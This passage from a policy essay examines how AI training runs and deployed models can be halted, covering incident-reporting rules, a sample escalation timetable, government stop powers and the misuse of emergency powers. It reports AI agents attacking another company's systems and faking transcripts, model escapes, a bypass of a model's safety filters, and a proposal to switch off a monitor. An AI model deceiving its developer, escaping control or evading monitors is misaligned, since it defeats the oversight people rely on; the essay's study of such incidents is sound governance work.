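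California's report needs only the date, the reason the incident qualifies, a short description, and whether internal use of a model was involved, so it could be complete before anyone knows what went wrong. Under the EU code, the company must send an update at least every four weeks while an incident remains unresolved, and must submit a final report, including an analysis of the cause, within 60 days of resolving it. It must also keep its records for at least five years.

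None of these rules requires a developer to report a stop just because it stopped work. A developer could halt all its training for a month because of a near miss without having to report it to anyone. The incident in the 2 a.m. case might not be reportable either. The model exchanged data with an outside network but injured no one, so in California the incident would probably be reportable only if the model had deceived its developer and the deception showed a materially greater catastrophic risk.

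The Hugging Face attack is a harder case. The agents' faked transcripts look like deception, but California excludes behaviour that appears in an evaluation designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing whether the agents could exploit software flaws, not whether they would deceive it, so the exclusion arguably doesn't apply. Under the EU code, an attack on another company's systems looks like a serious cybersecurity breach. But the model mainly responsible was an internal prototype that OpenAI didn't intend to release, and EU duties apply mostly to models on the market. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework leaves the same uncertainty, since it covers internal models only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model getting around oversight.

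The framework doesn't resolve such doubts in advance. OpenAI promises to analyse whether each incident is reportable and to meet "the required deadlines", but doesn't list them. It may also hold a retrospective (an internal review of lessons learned) "if needed". For an incident serious enough to halt training, that review should be compulsory.

### A timetable for the 2 a.m. case

The timetable below illustrates how a developer might handle the invented 2 a.m. case and does not describe any company's rules. The first hour draws on Hastings-Woodhouse's protocol for pauses that any worker can start.

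| Time after the alert | Who must approve keeping the run off | Evidence due | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic halt | Nobody | The monitor's alert | The alert, a saved copy of the model, its transcripts and separate network logs, all in storage that nobody can edit |
| One hour | The engineer on call | Whether the contact was real, and which other runs use the same isolation software | A short note with names, times and reasons |
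| One day | The head of safety, or a named deputy if she is on a plane | What data went in or out, who outside the company is affected, and whether the law requires a report | A signed decision, and copies of any notices sent |
| One week | The chief executive | The cause, the proposed repair, and the results of attacks on the repaired system | A revised safety case, a dissent report and the team's reply |
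| One month | The board's safety committee | An outside reviewer's findings, the cost of the stop, and what still prevents a restart | Minutes with reasons, and a public summary |

The run can restart in the first hour only if the engineer and one person from outside the run's team agree that the alarm was false and record why. The manager has no vote. After that, a restart needs a revised safety case that the head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist all accept. The same requirement applies if the chief executive or the committee declines to extend the hold, so a chief executive who wants to protect a launch can't restart the run by letting the hold lapse.

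Deciding within a day whether to report leaves time to meet New York's 72-hour deadline and the EU's five-day deadline for a cybersecurity breach. But if the model might be endangering someone's life, the engineer should call the company's lawyers within the first hour, because California's 24-hour limit could apply.

If we use the earlier invented numbers for false alarms, about 100 of the 105 alarms a year would end in the first hour, and only about five would reach the head of safety. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September would have needed the chief executive's approval but not the board committee's. A stop of several weeks, like Anthropic's on its riskier training environments, might have reached the committee.

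The manager's request at 3 a.m. to switch off the monitor until Monday needs a separate rule. The head of safety or her deputy would have to approve it, and could do so only if another check replaced the monitor. The approval would expire after 24 hours, and the software would then turn the monitor back on automatically.

The timetable also has to cover alarms that staff dismiss. If the engineer and her colleague wrongly decide that the alarm is false, the run restarts and no senior person hears about it. Each month, someone outside the research teams should therefore reread a sample of these alarms and the reasons staff gave for dismissing them. Anthropic found in checks of its training environments that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, so the sample would probably include some real alarms.

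## When can a government order an AI developer to stop?

The timetable for the 2 a.m. case works only if the developer is willing to keep the run off. If its executives refuse or delay, someone outside the company has to order it, and few governments have a clear power to do so. The US government used export controls to give such an order in June 2026.

### The June directive

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It was the same model as Claude Mythos 5, which only a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers could use. Unlike Mythos 5, it had filters that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including those who worked for the company. Because Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, it withdrew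 both models from everyone.

Perez writes that the government justified the order by pointing to a demonstrated way around the safeguards. It cited national-security authorities but disclosed no specific finding. He also cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take Fable down, which left little time to dispute the evidence before complying.

Anthropic disputed both the evidence and the procedure. It objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had comparable abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. But it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

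The government loosened its restrictions on Mythos in late June. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the demonstrated bypass, and Fable returned worldwide on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. It is sensible to fix the fault before restoring access, and Perez notes that AI laws contain almost nothing about this stage.

The directive's legal basis is still unclear. The government has not published the directive, so most of what outsiders know about it comes from Anthropic's statement and press reports. An executive order on advanced AI, signed a week earlier, did not provide the legal authority. It asks developers to share new models with the government voluntarily, and its section on those models states that it authorises no compulsory licensing or approval.

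Export controls are also poorly suited to the danger the government described. They restrict who may receive a technology, and US law can treat sharing it with a foreigner inside the country as an export. The directive's terms would therefore have barred a foreign engineer at Anthropic from helping to fix the bypass while allowing an American criminal to keep using it.

### Seven binding laws

Perez looked for stopping powers in forty instruments whose main purpose is to govern AI, including national and state laws, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own frameworks. He left out laws on older activities that now involve AI, such as driving, and laws that only ban a particular output, such as deepfakes. He counted a provision as binding if it let a public authority order a halt, required a company to carry one out, or required a system to have a built-in means of stopping.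 Seven of the forty instruments had such a provision.

| Law | Who can order or must carry out a stop | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (2024) | The European Commission can restrict or withdraw general-purpose models; national authorities can do so for AI systems; businesses must suspend their own use of risky systems | Varies by provision |
| California AI Transparency Act (2024) | A provider must revoke a customer's licence within 96 hours, and the customer must stop using the system | The customer has altered the system so that it can no longer mark its output as AI-generated |
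| China, generative AI measures (2023) | Regulators can suspend a service | The provider refuses to correct a problem, or the circumstances are serious |
| China, human-like AI measures (2026) | The provider must limit or stop the service; regulators can also order it to stop | A major security threat, or a refusal to make corrections |
| South Korea, informatization act | The head of any central government agency can request a shutdown, and the recipient must comply unless it has good cause not to | Imminent harm to people's lives or bodies |
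| South Korea, AI act (2026) | The science minister can order a company to end a violation | An investigation finds a breach of safety duties |
| Vietnam, AI law (2025) | Developers and providers must repair, suspend or recall a system; government agencies can also require suspension or recall | A serious incident |

Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws deal with stopping an AI system while it is running. The rest mostly provide for cutting off a service or a customer, which may leave the system running elsewhere. None of the seven was written for a training run that has gone wrong at a developer.

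The laws also give little detail on how to carry out a stop. An AI agent depends on a model, the tools it can use, servers for its program, servers for the model, the chips inside them and a power supply, and different companies may control each of these. Shutting down the agent's program leaves the model available to everyone else, and instructions already sent may still take effect after the model is turned off. Perez found no law in force that covers the servers, chips or power supply, or that sets the order in which to stop the parts. The EU requires certain systems to halt in a "safe state" but doesn't define one. Only China's 2026 measures require a company to keep records when it stops a service.

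### The EU's power over models

The European Commission has the clearest existing power over the kind of model that OpenAI and Anthropic build. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require the provider of a general-purpose model, one that can perform many kinds of task, to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. A company that doesn't comply faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

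This power is a considerable improvement on the June directive because it is in a published statute and applies to the model itself, whatever its users' nationality. But it covers models on the European market, so it probably wouldn't reach a prototype that a company was testing internally in California, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. The Act also lets officials open a structured dialogue with the company before they request a measure. That is reasonable for a slow dispute about risk, but an agent attacking other companies could do a lot of damage during the dialogue.

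The Act's powers over particular AI systems are slower still. If a national authority finds that a system breaks the rules, it can give the company up to 15 working days to correct, withdraw or recall the system. Once the Act's duties for high-risk systems apply, those systems must also have a stop button or something similar. The button is for the people who oversee the system at the business using it, and no public authority has the power to press it.

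A business that has reason to think a high-risk system is dangerous must suspend its own use and tell the provider and the authority. If the provider then takes corrective action, it must inform the other companies involved. Perez criticises this arrangement because it sets the order in which companies notify each other but doesn't require anyone to confirm that the system has stopped. The duty to act can also fall on the wrong company, because a business that puts its own name on a high-risk system can become the legal provider even though the original developer still operates the technology.

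### How often does anyone stop a harmful system?

Perez studied what happens in practice using 1,400 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, classified each case separately under rules he fixed in advance. He settled disagreements between them by a set procedure and decided many of the hardest cases himself. He then excluded cases in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

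Nobody stopped the system in 972 of these cases, or about 80%. Public authorities ordered 99 of the 241 stops that did occur, 58 through agencies and 41 through courts. For example, California suspended the driverless-testing permit of Pony.ai, a self-driving car company, in 2021. Companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, platforms or cloud providers cut systems off in 34, and a technical cut-off inside the system stopped it in the remaining 32.

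Perez judged that a stop had been possible but unavailable in 632 of the 972 cases. In 506 of them, the means existed but nobody had the legal authority to use them or require their use, which appears to be a strong argument for new government powers. Even with such powers, a government might be unable to stop an AI agent, because the technology to do so was missing in 30 of the 35 cases involving agents.

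The figures probably leave out many stops that prevented harm, because the database contains reported failures. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. The two models' answers matched in about 80% of cases on what had stopped a system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 cases where the answers matched, mostly difficult ones, and changed five.

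The 506 figure also depends on how he classified deepfakes and similar content. He treated these cases as lacking a law, although he recognised that no technology can reliably screen such content in advance. Someone who gave that problem more weight would move many of them into the technical column. I think the study is better evidence that stops are rare than of what would make them common.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

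The most direct American proposal is the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced on 23 July. It would require large developers to maintain the ability to shut down their systems. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or shutdown after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence. Lieu argued that the government needs "clear authority and process to shut down rogue AI models" (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Lawmakers push for AI 'kill switch' after OpenAI models go rogue*, 2026).

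The bill would require developers to be able to stop a model from producing output, cut off access to it, suspend a particular pattern of use, and shut the system down. Having several options matters because the least disruptive one may be enough. In June, for example, Anthropic might have blocked the bypass without withdrawing Fable from everyone. The bill would also require the company to preserve the model's weights and operating records during a stop, a requirement Perez found in no other American proposal. It doesn't specify the order in which to use the four measures or cover servers, chips or power.

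The bill defines the kinds of incident that can trigger an order. TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) reports that these include a loss-of-control event and unintended conduct that causes a set level of harm. A loss-of-control event might come early enough for an order to prevent most of the damage, whereas an order that had to wait for harm could only stop the damage from growing.

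The maximum penalty is $20 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled after hack by rogue model*. A leading developer could afford that, unless each day of refusal counted as a separate violation. The EU's fine grows with a company's turnover, so it would be harder to treat as a cost of doing business.

The bill went to a House subcommittee on cybersecurity and infrastructure protection and had not become law by early October. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

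### California's proposed order

In 2024, California's legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which would have required the largest developers to be able to halt a model's training, the model itself and every version of it under their control. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. In September 2026, after the escapes at OpenAI and Anthropic, he ordered state agencies to recommend how to require a kill switch, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026).

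The resulting report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, came out in November. The state's Government Operations Agency prepared it with advice from the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. It proposes requiring developers to be able to shut down their own models and letting the state order them to do so. *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, a UA.News article relaying an account by Anadolu Agency, describes how such an order would work.

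Officials would first need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that people will lose control of the model. It is reasonable to hold them to a much higher standard than an engineer who wants a one-hour pause, because officials know less about the model and could disrupt many more people. Legislators would have to define "compelling", which could mean anything from a credible warning to near certainty.

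The power would apply when a company refuses to contain a system that has gone wrong, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. This leaves the first decision with the people who understand the system best. But a company could promise to act and then take days to do so. A statute should set a deadline, perhaps an hour after the state's warning, and treat silence or an inadequate response as a refusal.

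The state would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. If a model is misusing one tool, officials might order the company to disconnect that tool before they consider a full shutdown. This protects customers who are doing nothing dangerous. But choosing the measure requires technical knowledge that the state may have to get from the developer, which has a reason to recommend the mildest option. The independent verifiers the report proposes could help, because they would have access to the models and give regulators unredacted findings.

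An order would take effect at once. The developer could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it temporarily, but the model would stay off in the meantime. Otherwise a company could keep a dangerous model running for months just by filing a lawsuit. The developer bears the risk of a mistaken order at first, which is fair only if a judge can hear the case within days. In Canada, the first court ruling on the 2022 emergency came almost two years after it was declared.

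Officials would have to rescind the order once the imminent danger had passed, which prevents the state from keeping a model switched off indefinitely. But a model that is switched off usually poses no imminent danger, so a literal reading would require officials to lift an order as soon as it worked. A better test would be whether the danger is likely to return if the model restarts. The developer could meet that test by showing that it had found and repaired the fault, as Anthropic did in June.

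After every order, the Office of Emergency Services would investigate, identify lessons and update the state's safety guidance. If the office had also given the order, it would be investigating its own decision. The legislature could avoid this by giving the two jobs to different bodies.

A stop order works only if the state learns of the danger in time. The report would shorten the deadline for reporting critical incidents to 48 hours, but that is still far too long when an agent is attacking other companies. In July, Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing its source, and OpenAI took several more days to trace it to its own agents. No company refused to stop in that case, and until OpenAI traced the intrusion, the state would not have known which developer to order to stop.

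The report also recommends a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs its own successor without human input, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). A cap could apply outside an emergency, so it is closer to a moratorium than to an emergency stop.

None of these recommendations is law. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on 7 December. Newsom leaves office in early January, so his successor, Xavier Becerra, will probably decide whether to sign any bill that passes.

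### The ballot initiative

A 2025 proposal for a California ballot initiative would go further by creating a permanent regulator. The California Legislative Analyst's Office's *A.G. File No. 2025-034* (2026) explains that a seven-member commission would review developers' plans for preventing harm and certify them each year. It could issue emergency orders to address imminent catastrophic harm. In limited circumstances, it could also delay an expansion of a model's capabilities, which would let it intervene before an emergency.

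The commission would regulate companies that do substantial AI research in California, exceed size thresholds and control sufficiently capable systems. The size thresholds in the text filed with the California Attorney General include more than $500 million in annual revenue from AI and more than 500 employees in AI work. The commission would set the capability threshold itself, which would let it keep the rules up to date but also let it help decide the extent of its own authority.

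Fines could reach 20% of a company's California revenue for some violations. Executives could owe up to $1 million per violation for certain knowing breaches, and could face two to six years in prison for the most serious wilful conduct. These penalties would give executives a strong personal reason to obey an order. They might also make executives stop harmless work too readily, or discourage staff from putting bad news in writing.

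The analyst expects the commission to cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly paid by the companies, and warns that companies might move research or investment elsewhere. The review dates from January 2026 and comes before supporters collect signatures. According to UA.News, California still lacked the power to shut down a model as of November 2026, so the initiative has evidently not taken effect.

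### Emergency planning in China

China includes AI emergencies in its disaster planning. Its National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as an area for monitoring and prevention. In September 2025, a national standards committee issued guidelines for emergencies involving generative AI, which they divide into four levels of severity.

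*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares developers' safety frameworks with the four phases of China's emergency law. In the prevention phase, a developer would set capability thresholds and plan the safeguards each one requires. In the monitoring phase, it would regularly test its models for early signs of danger. The response phase would include suspending access to a dangerous model, and cloud companies might also cut off the model's hardware. In the recovery phase, the developer would investigate without blaming individuals, revise its rules and rehearse for the next incident.

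They find that safety frameworks fit the first two phases best. They recommend that Chinese regulators require every leading developer to have such a framework and to pass tests for catastrophic risks before registering a model for public use. Existing rules require security assessments, but these focus mainly on content and ordinary security.

The comparison helps separate preparing for an emergency from responding to one. A framework may identify a dangerous model in advance, but someone still needs authority to stop it if the safeguards fail. But the paper is a policy proposal based on documents, and it doesn't test whether frameworks have made emergencies less likely. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that frameworks work best for risks that developers can foresee and measure, and that they depend on companies keeping their word.

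A government can restrict the use of an AI system without giving its developer an order. OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent that anyone could copy, spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. Chinese regulators responded by restricting its use at state-owned enterprises and government agencies, which the state could direct because it controls them.

### The case for a state power

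The main argument for letting a government order a halt is that a company may refuse to stop, or wait too long, because it pays for the halt while others may suffer most of the harm. Anthropic's current policy does not require the company to delay if it is level with a reckless competitor. OpenAI can lower some safeguards if a rival lacks them. A company could therefore follow its own rules and still continue work that most outsiders would want stopped.

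A government can also stop several companies at once, which no single developer can do. That would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of halting, at least among companies in the same country. An order against only one company wouldn't have this effect and might help that company's rivals.

A government may need the power to order a stop, even though OpenAI and Anthropic did stop when they discovered serious incidents in 2026. No one can tell from the public record how often managers rejected a request to stop, and other developers may be less careful. Even if a government almost never used the power, executives who knew that the state could intervene would have a reason to act first. They might also have a reason to hide an incident, so the power needs to come with reporting duties and protection for whistleblowers.

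### Error and coercion

Officials could stop a safe model by mistake. They would be judging unfamiliar technology under pressure, and missing a catastrophe would hurt them politically much more than ordering an unnecessary shutdown. Businesses would lose services they depend on. In June, the cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers who were using Mythos lost a tool for finding security flaws. Senate Bill 1047 partly addressed this problem by requiring developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure.

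A mistaken first order does less harm if it is narrow and short. For example, a government might suspend one function for 24 hours and need stronger evidence to extend the suspension. This argument is stronger for a training run than for a service that hospitals or power companies use every day.

A government could also threaten a shutdown to get something else it wants. Abolishing formal powers wouldn't remove this danger, because officials can apply pressure without them. Around the time of the June directive, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, although the arrangement was voluntary. A statute that required written reasons and allowed a quick appeal would at least give a company grounds to refuse an improper request. A government willing to ignore the statute could still punish the company in other ways, such as cancelling its contracts.

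### Speech

In the United States, a developer might argue that an order to withdraw a model violates the First Amendment, because people use models to write and to receive information. The closest precedent, *Bernstein v. US Department of Justice* (1999), also involved export controls. A federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a mathematician to get a licence before publishing encryption code. The court later withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules, so the decision isn't binding.

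The worry about censorship has some basis in existing law. China's 2023 measures let regulators suspend a service that fails to correct illegal content, and Perez describes China's AI rules as built for controlling information. An American statute would be easier to defend if it applied to what a system does, such as breaking into computers, and not to the opinions it expresses. A model that explains how to make a biological weapon would still be a difficult case, because the danger comes only from its words and a shutdown would also block its harmless answers.

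### Copies beyond reach

Even a lawful and well-judged order may not stop every copy of a model. If a developer has published the weights, people can keep running the model after the developer has shut down its own service. A foreign company may also ignore the order. California's power would be narrower than a federal one, and the state's largest developers could move some of their research elsewhere in the country.

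Deletion orders have a similar weakness. In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Everalbum, a photo-app company, to destroy models it had built using people's faces without proper consent. Perez points out that outsiders can't easily confirm such a deletion, so the agency relied on the company's sworn statement.

These limits are a strong objection to relying on shutdown orders alone, but less so to having them at all. In 2026, the most worrying incidents involved models running on computers that a known developer controlled or could cut off. An order could reach those computers, provided someone had detected the problem. After a developer releases the weights, the government would have to act against each operator or its hosting company separately. A power to stop a dangerous model is therefore most valuable before release, the stage that the EU's power over models covers least.

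## How can emergency powers be misused, and what limits the misuse?

Anyone with the power to halt dangerous AI work, or to waive a rule against it, can also use that power for other ends. Five kinds of failure need separate treatment, because a safeguard against one may do nothing to prevent another and sometimes makes it worse.

- A leader overrides the people who are supposed to check her. For example, a chief executive calls a rival's progress an emergency, waives a test that her safety team considers essential, and tells the board afterwards.
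- A faction or insider uses a stop to take control or do damage. Directors who want to get rid of the chief executive might halt his main project and give its computers to an ally. An employee working for a competitor might raise false alarms.
- A government uses a stop to coerce a company. The June 2026 directive took two models off the market without a published order, and officials could threaten the same thing to win an unrelated dispute.
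- The emergency never ends, so a temporary waiver or halt becomes the normal state of affairs.
- Nobody uses the power when it is needed.

Most of the evidence comes from governments. It also comes from emergencies they declared, so it shows little about the ones they should have declared but didn't.

### Emergencies and democratic decline

*Contracting for Catastrophe* (Voigt, 2021) reports that about nine in ten national constitutions have emergency provisions, up from around seven in ten at the end of the Second World War. The political scientists Anna Lührmann and Bryan Rooney asked whether democracies are more likely to decline while emergency powers are in use. They combined records of declared emergencies with ratings from the Varieties of Democracy Institute (V-Dem), which asks more than 3,000 experts to assess countries' political systems. The ratings show 54 cases in which a democracy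 eroded substantially or broke down.

Lührmann and Rooney (2019), in *When Democracy has a Fever*, found that democracies were 59% more likely to erode under a state of emergency. The second edition, *Autocratization by Decree* (2020), put the figure at 75%, though its sample also covered sixty democracies between 1974 and 2016. The size of the effect therefore seems to depend on how the researchers set up the analysis.

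Both figures are relative. If a democracy had a hypothetical 2% chance of starting to decline in an ordinary year, a 75% increase would raise it to 3.5%. Most emergencies would still pass without a decline. But *Trump declared a controversial state of emergency. That can erode democracy* (Good Authority, 2019) reports that 86% of the democracies where an emergency and a decline coincided eventually collapsed.

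Lührmann and Rooney allowed for other influences, such as economic development and inequality, but a correlation between emergencies and democratic decline can't show that emergencies cause the decline. A country in serious trouble is more likely both to declare an emergency and to lose its democracy. They compare an emergency to a fever, which may be a symptom of an illness and may also make it worse. In Turkey, after a failed coup in 2016, President Erdoğan's government used emergency powers to jail more than 40,000 people and dismiss more than 140,000 from their jobs. But Tortolini (2026), in *State of Emergency and Democratic Backsliding*, dates the start of Turkey's decline to 2011, so the emergency accelerated a decline that was already under way.

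Governments also choose when to declare an emergency. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2018), in *Why Do Governments Call a State of Emergency?*, found that governments are more likely to declare one over political turmoil when the country is also in an economic crisis. A leader who already plans to weaken the courts may declare an emergency to do so.

In *The abuse of emergency provisions*, Peltz compared different kinds of emergency in established democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with a decline in democracy, but those declared over domestic events caused by people were. This suggests that holding extra powers is not enough by itself to corrupt a government. Perhaps the risk is greatest when a government can treat its opponents as part of the emergency, although unrest may also damage democracy directly. Peltz found abuse less likely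 where a country had an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate the government.

### Do broader powers save lives?

The usual defence of emergency powers is that they help a government deal with the emergency. The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt, in *Emergencies*, tested this claim using natural disasters, which a government can't stage. They studied up to 1,511 country-years from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011, each with a significant disaster.

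They scored each country's constitution on two indices from 0 to 1. One measures how easily the executive can declare an emergency. The other measures how much power a declaration gives the executive to dissolve parliament, suspend rights, and seize property or censor the media. They then estimated how each index related to the number of deaths, allowing for the number of people the disaster affected, the country's population and income, its form of government, and deaths in the previous year.

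The ease of declaring an emergency made no clear difference to deaths overall, but deaths were clearly higher where the constitution granted more extensive powers. The coefficient was 0.807 on the logarithm of deaths, so a country whose constitution granted all three powers would have about 2.2 times as many deaths as an otherwise similar country that granted none (e^0.807 ≈ 2.2). Adding one of the three in full would mean about 31% more deaths (e^(0.807 ÷ 3) ≈ 1.31). The power to suspend rights accounted for most of the effect.

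Bjørnskov and Voigt treat this as evidence of causation, because countries that suffer more from disasters do not have more permissive constitutions. That addresses the concern that frequent disasters lead countries to adopt strong powers, but it doesn't rule out a hidden difference, such as a corrupt civil service, that leads to both permissive constitutions and poor rescue work. The results were also similar whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which is surprising if people die because governments misuse the powers. The study does undermine the claim that broader powers save lives, since it found no sign that they do.

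Benmelech and Monteiro (2026), in *War and Democratic Backsliding*, found that becoming more autocratic does not improve a country's chance of winning a war. They conclude that war gives executives an opportunity to expand their authority but does not require them to.

Stricter procedures don't always help. In *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*, Bjørnskov, Voigt and Khesali (2022) identified 115 of 853 emergency declarations, or about 13%, as unconstitutional. Such violations were more common in autocracies than in democracies, but they were also more common where a second chamber of parliament had to approve the declaration. Each extra requirement is another rule that a leader can break, and a leader who expects the chamber to refuse may declare an emergency without asking for its approval.

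### From governments to companies

State emergency powers mostly resemble powers to set rules aside, so these findings are much less relevant to powers to stop work. A chief executive who wants to waive a safety test has the same reason as a president to exaggerate the danger and prolong the exception.

A company is less dangerous than a state in some respects. It cannot jail its critics, its employees can resign, and courts and regulators have authority over it. But it has no elections or opposition party, and it can keep a decision secret much more easily. Nobody has studied enough emergencies in companies to know which of these differences matter more.

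The Israel Democracy Institute examined five stable democracies that became substantially more autocratic. Their leaders used formal emergency powers, other powers with the same effect, and talk of emergency that made particular measures seem urgent. Talk of emergency is probably the easiest of these for an AI company to imitate. A chief executive who describes every launch as a race the country must win may get staff to skip steps without invoking any emergency clause, and a review that begins only when someone invokes the clause would miss this.

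### Article 48

Article 48 of Germany's 1919 constitution let the president take the measures necessary to restore public safety, including using the army and temporarily suspending seven basic rights. The check on this power looks strong on paper, since the president had to inform the parliament, the Reichstag, immediately and withdraw any measure at its request.

Friedrich Ebert, Germany's first president, used Article 48 of the Weimar constitution more than 130 times, including against armed uprisings and during the hyperinflation of 1923, and the republic survived. The decisive misuse came in July 1930. The Reichstag rejected a government finance bill, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by emergency decree. The Reichstag then used its right to cancel the decree. Hindenburg responded by dissolving the Reichstag under a different article and issuing a new version of the decree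 while no parliament was sitting to object.

In the election that followed, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, who feared another election, then tolerated government by decree. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while the president issued around 60 emergency decrees. After the Reichstag building burned in February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree for Hitler, by then chancellor, that suspended basic rights. It stayed in force until 1945. Article 48 contributed to the republic's collapse by letting governments carry on for almost three years without a parliamentary majority, though the Depression and the weakness of the democratic parties also mattered.

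### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law on 3 December 2024 and accused opposition lawmakers of anti-state activity. The constitution permits martial law only in war or a comparable national emergency. Analysts thought his real reason was the opposition's refusal to pass his budgets, according to International IDEA's *Parliament swiftly overturns president's martial law decree* (2024).

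Yoon's martial law decree banned all political activity, including the work of the National Assembly, according to CSIS's *Yoon Declares Martial Law in South Korea*. DW reported that lawmakers fought their way past police and soldiers into the building while parliamentary staff barricaded the chamber. At 1:03 a.m. the 190 members present, out of 300, voted unanimously to lift martial law. Soldiers soon began to withdraw, and at 4:29 a.m. Yoon said he would comply, according to Ahram Online's *24 hours of chaos*. The Assembly impeached him on 14 December, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office the following April.

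Yoon later said he had never meant to prevent the vote. But Human Rights Watch (2024) reported that the commander of the special forces team that entered the building said he had received orders to keep more than 150 members from gathering, the number needed to end martial law.

Germany's Weimar constitution let a parliamentary majority cancel an emergency, and South Korea's constitution does too. The important difference is that President Hindenburg could dissolve the German parliament, while a South Korean president can't dissolve the National Assembly. Article 77 of the South Korean constitution lets martial law restrict certain rights and the powers of the executive and the courts, but it doesn't mention the Assembly's powers. Yoon's ban on the Assembly's work was therefore hard to defend legally, which gave soldiers and officials a reason to hesitate. Germany's present constitution closes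 the gap that Hindenburg used, because it forbids dissolving parliament during a state of defence.

Circumstances mattered as well as design. South Korea's opposition held a legislative majority, whereas the parties in the Reichstag could not agree on a government to replace the one they had defeated. South Korean lawmakers also had to get into the parliament building, and they might have failed if the soldiers had arrived sooner or used more force. As at OpenAI in November 2023, the outcome depended heavily on whether subordinates would carry out an order from the top.

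An AI developer's board could face a milder version of the same problem. If directors can cancel an override only at a meeting, a chief executive whose staff run the video system and send out the papers can delay that meeting. Directors need a way to contact each other and read the company's safety records without going through management.

### Can rules bind anyone in an emergency?

Legal theorists disagree about whether checks like these can work. Carl Schmitt, a German jurist who later joined the Nazi party, argued in *Political Theology* (1922) that no rule can describe an emergency in advance. He concluded that real authority belongs to whoever decides that an emergency exists and what to do about it. In 1932 he went to court to defend the national government's use of Article 48 to take over the state of Prussia.

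The first part of Schmitt's argument is hard to deny, since no AI developer could have listed in advance every way that an agent might escape. But the law doesn't therefore have to leave everything to one person. A rule can settle who may declare an emergency, how long the declaration lasts and who may reverse it, without defining every danger. When Yoon decided that an emergency existed, the Assembly reversed him within hours.

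Oren Gross, in *Chaos and Rules* (2003), accepts that officials may sometimes need to do what the law forbids, but he would not change the law to permit it. He would have the official break the rule, admit it openly, and let the public decide afterwards whether to approve or punish her, for example through the legislature, a jury or an election. This avoids loosening ordinary law to fit the emergency. Because the official can't be sure of approval, she also has a reason to break the rule only when she thinks it necessary.

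One objection to the proposal is that a frightened public may approve almost anything, particularly if the harm falls on an unpopular minority. It also depends on the official's honesty. A chief executive who skips a test can keep quiet about it, so the proposal would be a poor rule for overrides in a private company. It would work better for an engineer who halts a run without permission, because she can't easily hide the halt, the damage is usually reversible, and her superiors can judge her reasons the next morning.

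Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule are more willing to trust the executive. In *Terror in the Balance* (2007) they argue that the executive has the best information and can act fastest, so courts and legislatures should defer to it during an emergency. They accept that executives make mistakes, but argue that judges have no special skill at telling a necessary measure from an abusive one, and may block either. In *The Executive Unbound* (2011) they add that public opinion and elections restrain American presidents more than law does.

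Posner and Vermeule's case for speed is strong when someone has to stop a system that is already doing harm. It is weaker as a case for broad powers, because neither the disaster study nor the research on war found that giving the executive more power led to better results. Bjørnskov and Voigt also concluded in 2018 that constitutions constrained even governments that had taken power in a military coup, which is hard to reconcile with the view that law hardly matters. And the political restraints that Posner and Vermeule rely on are mostly absent inside a company, where employees do not elect the chief executive and customers seldom learn which tests she waived.

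In *The Constitution of Law* (2006), David Dyzenhaus argues that legislatures, courts and specialist tribunals can design forms of review suited to emergencies, so governments need not choose between rigid rules and a free executive. One example is a tribunal where security-cleared lawyers test secret evidence on behalf of a detainee who is not allowed to see it. He warns against "grey holes", procedures that look like review but leave the government free to do what it likes. He thinks they are worse than having no law at all, because they make the government's conduct look lawful. Vermeule has replied that grey holes are unavoidable, since no legislature can foresee everything and judges will go on deferring when they doubt their own competence.

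A developer can choose how large the gaps are, though Vermeule may be right that some will always exist. A safety committee that sees only the documents management selects would be a grey hole. An outside evaluator who can read confidential transcripts and has the right to publish a dissent would be much closer to the lawyers in Dyzenhaus's tribunal.

### How a few leaders could take control through AI

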